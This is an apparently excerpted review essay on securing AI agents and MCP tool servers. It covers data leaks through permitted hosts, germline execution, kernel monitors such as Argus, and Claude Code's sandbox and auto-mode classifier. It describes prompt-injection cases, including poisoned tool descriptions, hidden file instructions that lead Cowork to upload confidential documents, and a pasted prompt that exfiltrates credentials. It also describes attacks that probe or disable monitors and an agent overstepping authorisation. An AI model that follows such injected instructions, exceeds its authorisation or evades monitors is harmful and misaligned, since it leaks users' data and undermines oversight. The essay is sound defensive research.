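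Even with restricted permissions, an attack could still misuse the access that the job requires. Bühler and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes documentation for a software project, using one server for files and another for web pages. A poisoned description contains instructions for the model to erase every file it reads and send the contents to an outside address. AgentBox prevents this by giving the file server read-only access to the code and letting the web server contact only the documentation site. But the agent also has permission to write the project's README, so the same attack could still erase that file.

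Hosts are harder to limit in this way than files, because a permitted host can receive anything the server has read. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found that permissions for individual calls have the same weakness when sensitive text is sent as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, later tested limits on destinations against a tool built to exploit this weakness.

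## A signed tool that leaks data to a permitted address

In November 2026, Aun and colleagues tested a validly signed document tool that could still disclose confidential files. They ran it under MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's sandbox for MCP tool servers, with and without the sandbox's kernel controls. Those controls stopped the tool from sending data to an unlisted host, but not from adding confidential data to a request that the policy allowed.

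### What a signature establishes

A publisher signs a release by running the release's exact bytes through a calculation that needs a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the resulting signature, and the check fails if even one byte has changed. A user's software can also pin the key so it accepts updates only from the same publisher.

Such a check could have exposed the fake Postmark server if the user already had the real publisher's key, because the impostor couldn't have produced a signature that matched it. It doesn't protect against hidden code in a release that the publisher signed. In 2024, for example, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of the compression library XZ contained a backdoor, although the project's maintainer had signed them.

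Attackers can also misuse a publisher's own release process. In May 2026, they used that of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, to publish malicious versions of 42 packages. These came with valid attestations, which are signed statements of how and where a package was built. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind the attestation standard, the attackers had taken a legitimate signing credential from the build machine, so nobody could tell their attestations from genuine ones.

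In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the security company StepSecurity says that an attestation confirms which pipeline produced a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". StepSecurity also described the attestations as meeting SLSA's Build Level 3, but SLSA disagrees because the build platform lacked the isolation this level requires. Stricter isolation makes it harder for outsiders to obtain an attestation, but it doesn't stop a publisher from hiding code in the source.

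### How MCPGuard-Dynamic works

Meta released MCPGuard-Dynamic as open source on 27 May 2026. Like AgentBound, it limits a tool server to what a policy allows. The policy covers files, programs and network destinations. A proxy handles the protocol messages, and four eBPF programs enforce the policy in the Linux kernel. Judging by their names, the eBPF programs run when a process opens a file, makes a connection, starts another program or creates a copy of itself.

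*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that eBPF programs attached to the kernel's security hooks run before a sensitive operation completes and can stop it by returning an error. Programs attached to tracepoints run after the event, so they can only raise an alert. MCPGuard-Dynamic enforces its policy through the security hooks, so it is a form of process confinement.

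### The comparison with and without kernel controls

Aun and colleagues built MCPGuard-Dynamic from Meta's public code, left its enforcement code unchanged and wrote policies that gave the test tool only the access it needed. In each run, the same series of six tool calls summarised personnel and board documents, sent an invoice to an outside service and posted a summary of a press release on a public blog. The outside service, which used optical character recognition (OCR) to turn scanned pages into text, was allowed to see finance documents but not personnel or board documents.

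Every confidential document contained a random marker. A separate program recorded everything that reached the outside services and counted a leak when a marker arrived somewhere it shouldn't have.

The researchers compared five versions of the tool:

- an honest version
- `direct`, which sent data straight to an unlisted host
- `pool`, which kept documents from earlier calls and included them in the next request to the OCR service
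- `smuggle`, which added files that the policy let it read but the call didn't need
- `launder_text`, which was supposed to leak earlier data through its replies to the agent

They ran each version three times under each of seven configurations, which makes 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 runs.

| Configuration | What it applies | Leaks by `direct` | Leaks by `pool` | Leaks by `smuggle` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
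| C-AB | A reproduction of AgentBound | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C-app | Controls outside the kernel | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C-ebpf | The kernel programs | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C-AB+ebpf | The AgentBound reproduction and the kernel programs | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C-full | The proxy, the policy and the kernel programs | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C-full-percall | The same, with the policy applied again at each call | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

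Aun and colleagues describe only C0 and the last two configurations, so the other four descriptions are inferences from the names. The honest version leaked no data. `launder_text` leaked none either, but it also failed to leak under C0, where nothing was stopping it, so its result can't be used to judge the defences.

The results for `direct` show what the kernel controls add, because the tool opened its own connection to the unlisted host, outside the message channel. The C-AB result shouldn't count against AgentBound itself, whose container firewall blocked such connections in Bühler and colleagues' tests.

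Three trials per cell are too few to estimate a leak rate, but one success is enough to show that a policy permits a leak, and `pool` and `smuggle` each succeeded in all 21 runs. The statistical evidence that the kernel controls stop `direct` is weaker, because zero leaks in 12 runs is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. The better reason to trust this result is that the kernel applies a fixed rule, so it should refuse the same unlisted address every time.

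### Why this is a limit of destination rules

Suppose the agent gives the tool a salary sheet in the first call and an invoice in the third. The tool needs to send the invoice to the OCR service. An honest tool would send nothing else, but `pool` also sends the salary sheet.

A destination rule is based on which process is connecting and to which address. Both are the same for the honest tool and for `pool`, so the rule must allow both requests or block both. If it blocks them, the tool can't do its job. Applying the policy again at each call doesn't help, because the process keeps running between calls and the salary sheet stays in its memory.

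A message inspector can do no more here than it could with the fake Postmark server, because the tool sends the combined request over its own connection to the OCR service.

Aun and colleagues therefore call the leak a limit of this kind of confinement, not a flaw in MCPGuard-Dynamic. Meta's system controls where a process may send data, but Meta doesn't claim that it controls which documents each request contains. They saw no need to notify Meta because there was no vulnerability to fix. Claude Code's network filter also restricts domains without inspecting the traffic, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may make exfiltration possible.

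A proxy that reads the traffic between the tool and the OCR service might catch some of these leaks. In the Postmark case, such a proxy could compare two short lists of recipients. Here it would have to check whether a request contains only the invoice, which is much harder because the tool may have converted or compressed the pages, and hidden code could disguise the extra data.

The harm from the leak depends on who runs the permitted service. If the tool's publisher runs the OCR service, the publisher receives the salary sheet. If an independent company runs it, that company gets a document it shouldn't have, but the publisher still needs some way to obtain it. Aun and colleagues assume that the attacker may control any destination, which is reasonable for a tool that comes with its publisher's own web service but less obviously so for a tool that connects to a large independent provider.

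### The 91 generated variants

To test more than their own handwritten code, Aun and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, write hidden routines for a note-reading tool that comes with MCPGuard-Dynamic. The 189 attempts produced 92 distinct packages, and the team kept the 91 that worked like the original tool and leaked data when no defence was active.

| Where the variant sent data | Variants | Stopped by an egress allowlist |
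|---|---|---|
| A host belonging to the attacker | 71 | 71 |
| A host that the policy permits | 20 | 0 |

The allowlist stopped 78% of the variants, but that figure depends on how many variants of each family the researchers generated and kept, so it doesn't estimate how well allowlists work against real attacks. They asked the model for five families, and one, with 20 members, was designed to use permitted requests. The useful result is the clean split between the two rows. Aun and colleagues also say that the collection isn't an independent benchmark and doesn't show how common such code is.

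Checks before installation also missed much of the hidden code. The researchers hand-wrote 52 signed releases with hidden code. After they obfuscated the code, a scan of the source flagged one of the 52. They also ran each release for three calls on decoy data and watched for leaks, and this test flagged 28. Code that waits for a later call or a particular document can pass such a test.

### Germline execution

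Since hidden code can misuse any data it holds, Aun and colleagues propose limiting the data each running copy of a tool receives. They call this germline execution, after August Weismann's nineteenth-century theory that what a body acquires during life doesn't pass into its germ cells. Here the germline is a process that has loaded the tool's code but never receives user data.

The system needs two kinds of information from whoever deploys it. Every document has a label, such as *finance* or *hr*, and every destination has a clearance, the set of labels it may receive. A document may go to a destination only if

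label(document) ⊆ clearance(destination)

which means that the clearance includes every part of the document's label. The OCR service has the clearance {finance}, so it may receive the invoice, labelled {finance}, but not the salary sheet, labelled {hr}.

For each call, a trusted program called the broker works out which documents each recipient may see. It then makes one or more fresh copies of the germline process, gives each copy only the documents that its recipients may see, and destroys the copies when the call ends. The copies have no network access, so they must pass every outgoing request to the broker.

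In the example with separate calls, the third call runs in a copy that has never held the salary sheet. The hidden code in `pool` still runs, but it finds nothing from the first call to add to the request. Restarting the tool before every call would have the same effect.

A restart isn't enough when one call needs both documents. Suppose the agent asks the tool to annotate the invoice, using the salary sheet as a reference. The agent may see both, but the OCR service may see only the invoice. The broker therefore makes two copies and runs them one after the other:

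| | Copy for the OCR service | Copy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Full contents | Full contents |
| Salary sheet | Name only | Full contents |
| Request to the OCR service | The broker sends it | The broker compares it with the first copy's request but doesn't send it |
| Result of the call | The broker discards it | The agent receives it |

If the second copy's request matches the first copy's, the broker gives the second copy the reply the OCR service already sent. An honest tool can then finish its work without contacting the service twice. If the requests differ, the broker records the mismatch and returns an empty placeholder.

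Germline execution avoids the limit that Schneider identified for monitors that watch a single run. It doesn't have to determine whether a request depends on the salary sheet, because the copy that contacts the OCR service runs without the sheet's contents. The underlying technique, secure multi-execution, dates from 2010 and runs a program once for each security level.

Aun and colleagues prove a guarantee they call sink noninterference. A document's contents can affect the requests a destination receives only if that destination may see the document. The requests can also depend on saved data and earlier replies that are open to the destination, and on public information such as the tool's name. The proof holds for any code in the signed release, so nobody has to find the hidden routine first.

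Honest tools often need to keep data between calls, such as a login token. The broker stores this data with a label that covers everything the copy had received when it saved the data. If a tool saves part of a salary sheet and returns it in a later call, the reply still has the label *hr*. CaMeL and FIDES, which label each reply from the current call, can miss that the reply contains salary data. But a tool that keeps data only in its own memory loses it when the copy ends, so its developer has to change it to use the broker's storage.

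### Results against the other defences

The main test used 51 attack cases, each run three times, for 153 runs under each defence. Each of the first four defences in the table includes the ones above it.

| Defence | Runs with a leak | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned key | 114 | 74.5% |
| Labels on each reply | 108 | 70.6% |
| Limits on files and destinations | 51 | 33.3% |
| A new process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
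| Germline execution with one copy that holds all the documents | 9 | 5.9% |
| Full germline execution | 0 | 0% |

Limits on files and destinations prevented more leaks than any other single step, even though they can't control what goes to a permitted host. Restarting the process for every call prevented most of the remaining leaks. Someone who can't deploy germline execution could therefore still gain a lot from these two simpler measures, although how much depends on the mix of attacks.

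Aun and colleagues chose that mix themselves. They also designed the malicious tools, the policies, the test for leaks and the remedy, and the 153 runs amount to far fewer than 153 independent tests. They included attacks on germline execution itself, and the system refused to run two releases that tried to interfere during start-up. But an outside team might well find an attack that the designers didn't consider. The researchers plan to release their code with the conference version of the paper and to give other researchers the malicious tools on request.

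Only `pool` allows an exact comparison with MCPGuard-Dynamic. In a shared test setup, `pool` leaked in three of three runs under each of Meta's two strongest configurations and in none of three under germline execution. The researchers' own release of `smuggle` sent nothing in that setup, so the absence of leaks there doesn't count as a successful defense. In the larger test, `smuggle` leaked in 9 of 15 runs with only a signature check, in 3 of 15 with limits on files and destinations, and in none under germline execution.

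The leak counts also depend on the program that searched for the markers. It could decode text disguised in several ways, but hidden code might use a method it didn't recognise. The proof is stronger evidence because it covers any encoding, provided the prototype matches the proof's assumptions.

Preventing a leak doesn't always reveal that a tool is malicious. In the comparison with MCPGuard-Dynamic, germline execution raised no alarm about `pool`, because no copy had any forbidden data to put in a request. The user's documents were safe, but the user would have had no reason to remove the tool.

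### The cost of fresh copies

Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds in the main benchmark, between 2 and 28 times faster than starting a new process for each call. Forking the germline is quick because the code is already loaded. The copies run in sequence, so each one adds time. A task with three copies took 97 milliseconds, hardly less than the 103 milliseconds with a new process.

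In the honest session of the main test, 31 of the 33 calls needed one copy and the other two needed two copies. A company whose documents have many different labels could need more copies.

Aun and colleagues also made 780 calls to four official MCP servers without changing the servers' code. Apart from clock readings, the results matched those of the unprotected servers. The median time per call rose from between 1 and 18 milliseconds to between 39 and 110, depending on the tool, so the range of 10 to 49 milliseconds doesn't apply to every tool or machine. The delay is still small compared with the time a language model takes. When a model chose the calls, a typical task took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 under the other defences.

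### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the kernel, the broker, the signature checks and the labels are all correct. The prototype's core has 999 lines of code, which is short enough to analyse closely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. The Linux kernel, which keeps the copies apart, is too large to analyse that closely. If somebody labels the salary sheet *finance* by mistake, the broker will let the OCR service receive it.

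The proof also treats a call's arguments and document names as public. The copy that serves the OCR service receives the salary sheet's name, so a file name that mentions an employee's dismissal could leak. Ordinary MCP calls often put confidential text, such as the body of an email, directly in the arguments. The guarantee would cover that text only if it were sent as a labelled document.

The guarantee does not cover timing channels, such as the varying machine load that Lampson described. Aun and colleagues measured one at 38 to 48 bits per second when copies ran in parallel, and at no more than 0.61 bits per second when they ran in sequence. A salary below one million fits in 20 bits, so transmitting it at the lower rate would take about half a minute. That rate is far too slow for stealing a document collection, but it could be enough for a single number or a short password.

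A user can't make copies of a remote tool server, so the broker assumes that each reply may contain anything the server was ever allowed to receive, and labels the reply accordingly. In tests, this stopped a malicious remote tool but also blocked all three attempts to publish results from a benign one. Labels based only on the current call blocked one of the three attempts.

Germline execution also doesn't check whether the user wants a request made to a permitted service. A command to delete a file need not contain confidential data, so the broker could let it through. The broker would probably have let the fake Postmark server's requests through too, because the clearance applies to Postmark's address, not to the recipients named in a request.

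## Argus, a kernel monitor that has to judge intent

AgentBound and MCPGuard-Dynamic apply rules written before the tool runs. Such rules are hard to write for an open-ended task like fixing a failing test, because nobody knows in advance which files and hosts the agent will need. Argus, a Linux monitor that Kashyap and colleagues described in November 2026, tries to infer these from the user's request. Its eBPF programs can stop a system call before it takes effect, but a language model makes some of the decisions.

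People often assume that a control in the kernel can't misjudge anything, which confuses where a control acts with how it decides. NIST's *Glossary* has separate terms for the two: a policy decision point works out whether to allow access, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. Either way of deciding can go with either place:

| How the control decides | Acts on messages | Acts in the operating system |
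|---|---|---|
| By a fixed rule | Metere's closed list of tools | AgentBound, MCPGuard-Dynamic |
| By judgement | A guardrail that scans tool replies | Argus, when its fixed checks don't settle a case |

Argus therefore has the reach of enforcement and the error rate of detection.

### From the user's request to a stopped process

Argus protects agents that run shell commands and may read hostile text in web pages, files or search results. It works in six steps:

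1. Argus records the task by reading the agent's requests to its language model before encryption. It accepts text as the user's only if the same text came from the user directly, for example through the terminal.
2. A model lists the files and hosts that the task names, and what the user wants done with each. Argus discards any entry that the user's own words don't support. The agent also gets access to its working folder and to places that an administrator has listed, such as a package registry.
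3. Argus traces sensitive data. If a process reads an SSH key, for instance, Argus marks that process and any file or process that it passes data to. A marked process loses its automatic access to the administrator's listed hosts.
4. Fixed checks compare each operation with these permissions. Ordinary reads and changes inside the working folder go ahead. Argus holds other operations that could do harm, such as connecting to an unlisted host or deleting an older file.
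5. The semantic auditor, a separate language model, examines the held operations that the fixed checks can't approve. An operation goes ahead only if the auditor finds it consistent with the task, with a confidence of at least 0.7.
6. If the auditor doesn't approve, Argus kills the process that made the call, along with its descendants. The agent sees that its command failed and can try another way. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

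Suppose the user asks for a summary of `report.txt`. The agent is then allowed to read the file but not delete it. If hostile text gets the agent to try deleting it, the auditor can easily judge the attempt, because summarizing a file doesn't require deleting it. An unfamiliar web address during a research task is much harder to judge, since research often involves unfamiliar addresses.

Hostile text in a web page can't add to the permissions from step 2, because these come only from the user's words. The auditor is more exposed, because the file names and command arguments it examines may contain an attacker's text. Kashyap and colleagues instruct it to treat any instructions there as signs of an attack, but they don't assume it will always be right.

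### Results on ORBIT

Kashyap and colleagues built a benchmark, ORBIT, in which an agent runs real shell commands. It has 126 attack scenarios and 43 benign ones. A separate check looks for evidence that each attack worked, so Argus's alerts don't affect the score. The researchers ran every scenario five times with each of four models and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Defence success with Argus | Benign runs with a false alert | User's task completed with Argus |
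|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 72.1% | 4.7% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 63.1% | 27.9% | 97.6% |

With Argus, mean defence success was 74.1%, but this counts every failed attack, including those the agent's own model refused to carry out. Without Argus, the mean was already 45.5%. Claude Opus 4.7's perfect score is mostly due to the model rather than Argus.

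The overall rates also cover different sets of scenarios. In 15 scenarios the attack tries to switch off the monitor, and none succeeded. The paper's results for each attack type imply that all the rates without Argus leave these scenarios out, while GPT-5.1's rate with Argus includes them. Excluding them would lower GPT-5.1's defence success with Argus from 61.1% to 55.9%. Across the four models, Argus halved the number of successful attacks in the remaining scenarios, from 242 of 444 to 121.

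The following counts, calculated from the published percentages, show which attacks got through. Each row covers 60 scenarios, except the last, which covers 24.

| Type of attack | Successes without Argus | Successes with Argus |
|---|---|---|
| Running an attacker's commands | 16 | 1 |
| Leaking information from build logs | 44 | 4 |
| Stealing credentials | 18 | 5 |
| Instructions in the user's own task | 18 | 14 |
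| Instructions in local files | 47 | 28 |
| Instructions in web pages | 43 | 29 |
| Instructions in search results | 45 | 31 |
| Probing Argus's permission rules | 11 | 9 |

Of the 121 attacks that succeeded against Argus, 88 came through local files, web pages and search results. Kashyap and colleagues explain that these attacks use the same file reads, searches and web requests as ordinary work, so the fixed checks are rarely enough and the auditor has to decide. The auditor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better when the system-call record contains enough evidence.

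Argus was never designed to stop instructions in the user's own task, since it treats the user's request as the source of authority.

False alerts occurred in 14 of the 172 benign runs. Twelve of those 14 runs used GLM-5.2, including all five of its benign web tasks. Two models had no false alerts, but zero in 43 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7% at 95% confidence.

A false block usually stops one command rather than the whole task. Argus reduced task completion by only 0.7 percentage points on average. The paper's conclusion attributes the completion rates to benign runs, but its detailed results give them for runs under attack, so the rates don't measure how much false blocks disrupt ordinary work.

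The delay that Kashyap and colleagues measured was the 21.2 milliseconds Argus takes to attach to an agent. They call the overhead "operationally invisible", but they didn't report how long a held operation waits for the auditor, and that wait usually includes a call to a language model.

Argus's designers also ran CaMeL on ORBIT with GPT-5.1. CaMeL stopped 54.8% of the attacks and completed 77.0% of the tasks, while Argus stopped 61.1% and completed 98.2%. An independent team should repeat this comparison, because Argus's designers also designed the test.

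### Observing, and deciding beforehand

Argus builds on earlier work that linked an agent's model traffic to its system calls. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a monitor that observes but doesn't block. In one test, hostile text led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and condensed them to 37, and a second model correctly concluded that this was an attack, but only after the agent had sent the file. One attack isn't enough to establish a detection rate. The monitor slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

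Two later systems can block actions, but they need their rules in advance. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) loads rules into the kernel before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions but can't loosen existing ones. Rules can depend on earlier events. A rule can, for example, block a commit unless the tests have passed since the last code change.

Either a person or a model can write ActPlane's rules. In a test on 361 workplace and personal tasks, a model wrote them after reading only the task descriptions. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended in an unsafe outcome, and the rules prevented 78 of these (74%). The kernel applied the rules consistently, but the model had written some so broadly that they also matched harmless operations, and they triggered on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without them.

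ActPlane's 74% covers only tasks that went wrong without the defence, so it can't be compared directly with Argus's 74.1%. The comparable figure for Argus is 50%, but the two benchmarks differ too much to rank the systems.

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the final decision to a person. A model can suggest a setting for each listed file or folder, and the user then chooses `allow`, `deny` or `no_egress`. Under `no_egress`, a process may read the file but then loses network access, and so does any process that receives the data from it through a supported route. Schneider's theory permits this kind of strict substitute.

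ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of its security tests, which show that the kernel enforces the user's choices. The tests don't measure whether users choose well, and files that nobody listed get no protection. In benchmarks, ContractWarden increased running time by 12% to 13% in a virtual machine and by 36% to 62% on a faster physical machine. These benchmarks do little except open and read files, so the slowdown for a typical agent is probably much smaller.

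### What fixed rules cost

A fixed rule doesn't have to judge what the user wants, but it can block useful work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks under increasingly strict limits. The strictest policy allowed only listed hosts, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy prohibited.

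Somebody also has to turn general wishes into precise rules. Zheng, Wu and colleagues studied the agent instruction files of 64 software projects. They found 1,127 rules that software could check, but only 26.4% of these contained all the details needed to enforce them. "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, doesn't include the command that runs the tests.

Models can fill in such details, but they make mistakes. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* reports that a model writing access rules in a single attempt got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong, for instance by leaving out the rule that would block the action.

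People may avoid the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had participants without software backgrounds set standing rules for an agent. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who were asked to approve each action.

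*Contextual Agent Security* describes a compromise in which a model writes a policy for each task from trusted information and a deterministic check then applies it. The model can still get the policy wrong, but it writes the policy before the agent reads anything hostile, and someone can inspect it. Corrections can also help a lot, as in another ActPlane test where one round of revisions to the rules raised the share of violations detected from 77.2% to 94.7%.

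Argus's auditor decides later, when it can examine the actual operation. This suits tasks whose needs become clear only during the work, such as when an error message shows that the agent needs a package nobody had mentioned. But the user can't check the verdict in advance, and the evidence the auditor uses may already include an attacker's text.

### What a system call doesn't reveal

The kernel doesn't know what a user meant, so Anand's claim in *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level* that "only the kernel sees everything" is too strong even for one machine. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, point out that a prompt injection in a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no system-call rule. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, therefore treats kernel monitoring as a backstop for controls that can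 consider the user's intent.

Argus captures some of that intent by recording the user's request, but it can't determine what an action does on a remote service. Its network checks detect a connection to an address, but not whether the encrypted request reads a public issue or publishes a private file. Similarly, some of the 28 unsafe outcomes that ActPlane missed were changes inside a service, such as an edit to a database.

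Argus would probably not have stopped the leak of private GitHub repositories that Kashyap and colleagues cite as a reason for building it. Every step of the leak used GitHub, and connections to GitHub fitted the task because the user had asked about issues there. The private text also came from GitHub, not from a sensitive local file, so nothing would have caused Argus to mark the process.

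## Claude Code and Cowork, from permission prompts to sandboxes

Anthropic uses both judgement and fixed limits in two widely used products, Claude Code and Cowork. Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work, released in January 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic described how these controls had worked and where they had failed. Willison (2026), who often complains that sandbox makers document their products poorly, praised the account. However, Anthropic was writing about its own products, and the account's best-known figures are easy to misread.

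### Approval prompts

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers who could understand the commands. But within weeks some users had stopped paying attention, and usage data showed that they approved about 93% of the prompts.

By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user will also approve nearly everything if nearly every command is harmless. Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking permission about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, so some of them may be supervising the whole run instead of each step.

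A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run.

Anthropic also tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). Claude Code's automatic classifier, which can replace the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

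| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both controls would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer watching a production system might well do better. But the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is better evidence of fatigue than the overall approval rate.

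### A sandbox for shell commands

Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, built on Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, commands inside it can read files but can write only in the project folder and can't use the network. Because these limits apply to every command in the sandbox, Claude Code can run most commands without asking the user for permission.

Anthropic's October 2025 article *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced the number of prompts by 84% among the company's own staff. This figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. The later approval rate of 97% gives no sign that users read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, although it probably includes many users who never turned the sandbox on.

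According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but Claude Code's own file tools, hooks and tool servers still run directly on the user's machine. A program like the fake Postmark server would therefore run outside the sandbox.

### Auto mode

Auto mode replaces approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the route of an action:

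1. Claude Code allows file reads, searches and other actions that can't change anything.
2. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to tool servers, go to the classifier. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.
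5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer way. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds from it the agent's explanations, which might mislead the classifier, and the tool results, where hostile text usually arrives. Like Argus's auditor, the classifier has to decide whether an action fits what the user asked for.

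Anthropic measured errors on three sets of actions:

| Test | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The often-quoted 83% comes from the second row. An action is "overeager" when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it.

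With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 91% even if the sample were random. It wasn't, since Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. A request to clean up a pull request, for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

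Later tests gave very different miss rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Many of the risky changes in that test were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows without consulting the classifier. The ambiguity probably explains much of the rest, because a risky command that the user may have wanted is harder to judge than a clearly dangerous one.

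Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. Users also choose their own mode, so differences between users or tasks could explain part of the gap.

These results justify using auto mode instead of approving prompts by reflex. They don't show that it is better than careful review, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's own settings can't turn it on, which prevents a stranger from setting the user's level of supervision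 through a repository.

### A harmful request from the user

In February 2026, as an exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained routine setup steps and an instruction to send the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address. The colleague pasted it. When Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

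The result of 24 out of 25 measures how reliably this one prompt worked once somebody had pasted it, not how many employees would fall for such an email.

A monitor could see the whole request, and the agent's actions matched the instruction in the prompt. But the prompt came from the user, and Anthropic's model-based defences judged actions by what the user wanted. Argus's poor results on instructions in the user's own task suggest that it has the same weakness. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

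Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, namely a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach and a network rule that blocks the outside address. The file boundary is stronger because it works even if the attacker uses a permitted address. The built-in sandbox doesn't provide this boundary by default, since it lets commands read files outside the project. A developer who wants the agent to manage cloud servers can't withhold every credential, and would have to give it one with few permissions.

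The word "only" may now be too strong. Auto mode has since gained a category of actions, including sending secrets to an outside address, that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user asked for. Users who want such a transfer have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier therefore no longer has to judge whether the user consented, which is the question the February prompt exploited. But it still has to recognise a leak, and Anthropic's article doesn't report rerunning the February prompt.

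Staff created a small risk during the investigation by sharing the working prompt on Slack, which somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read. The company added a marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Cowork and the permitted address

Many Cowork users can't read shell commands, so asking them to approve each one would have offered little protection. Anthropic ran the first version of Cowork entirely inside a virtual machine. The machine could reach only the folder the user had selected and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stayed outside the machine, and an egress allowlist restricted its network access.

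The list had to include Anthropic's own API, because Cowork needs it to reach its model. Two days after the release, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a leak through that address. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property documents and then adds a file from elsewhere that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and uploads a loan document to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval.

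The network rule worked as written, but it had the same weakness that Aun and colleagues later measured in MCPGuard-Dynamic. Anthropic now treats adding an address to an allowlist as allowing every function available there, which in this case included uploading files to anyone's account.

Anthropic's account lists the leak under the heading "Risk we missed". However, PromptArmor says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the flaw in Claude.ai chat, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. If so, Anthropic knew about the flaw but missed how much it would matter in a product with access to people's files.

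The upload differed from Cowork's normal traffic in whose credentials it carried:

| | Normal Cowork request | Upload in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Anthropic's API | Anthropic's API |
| Credentials | The virtual machine's session token | The attacker's API key |
| Allowed by the original destination rule | Yes | Yes |
| Allowed by the repaired proxy | Yes | No |

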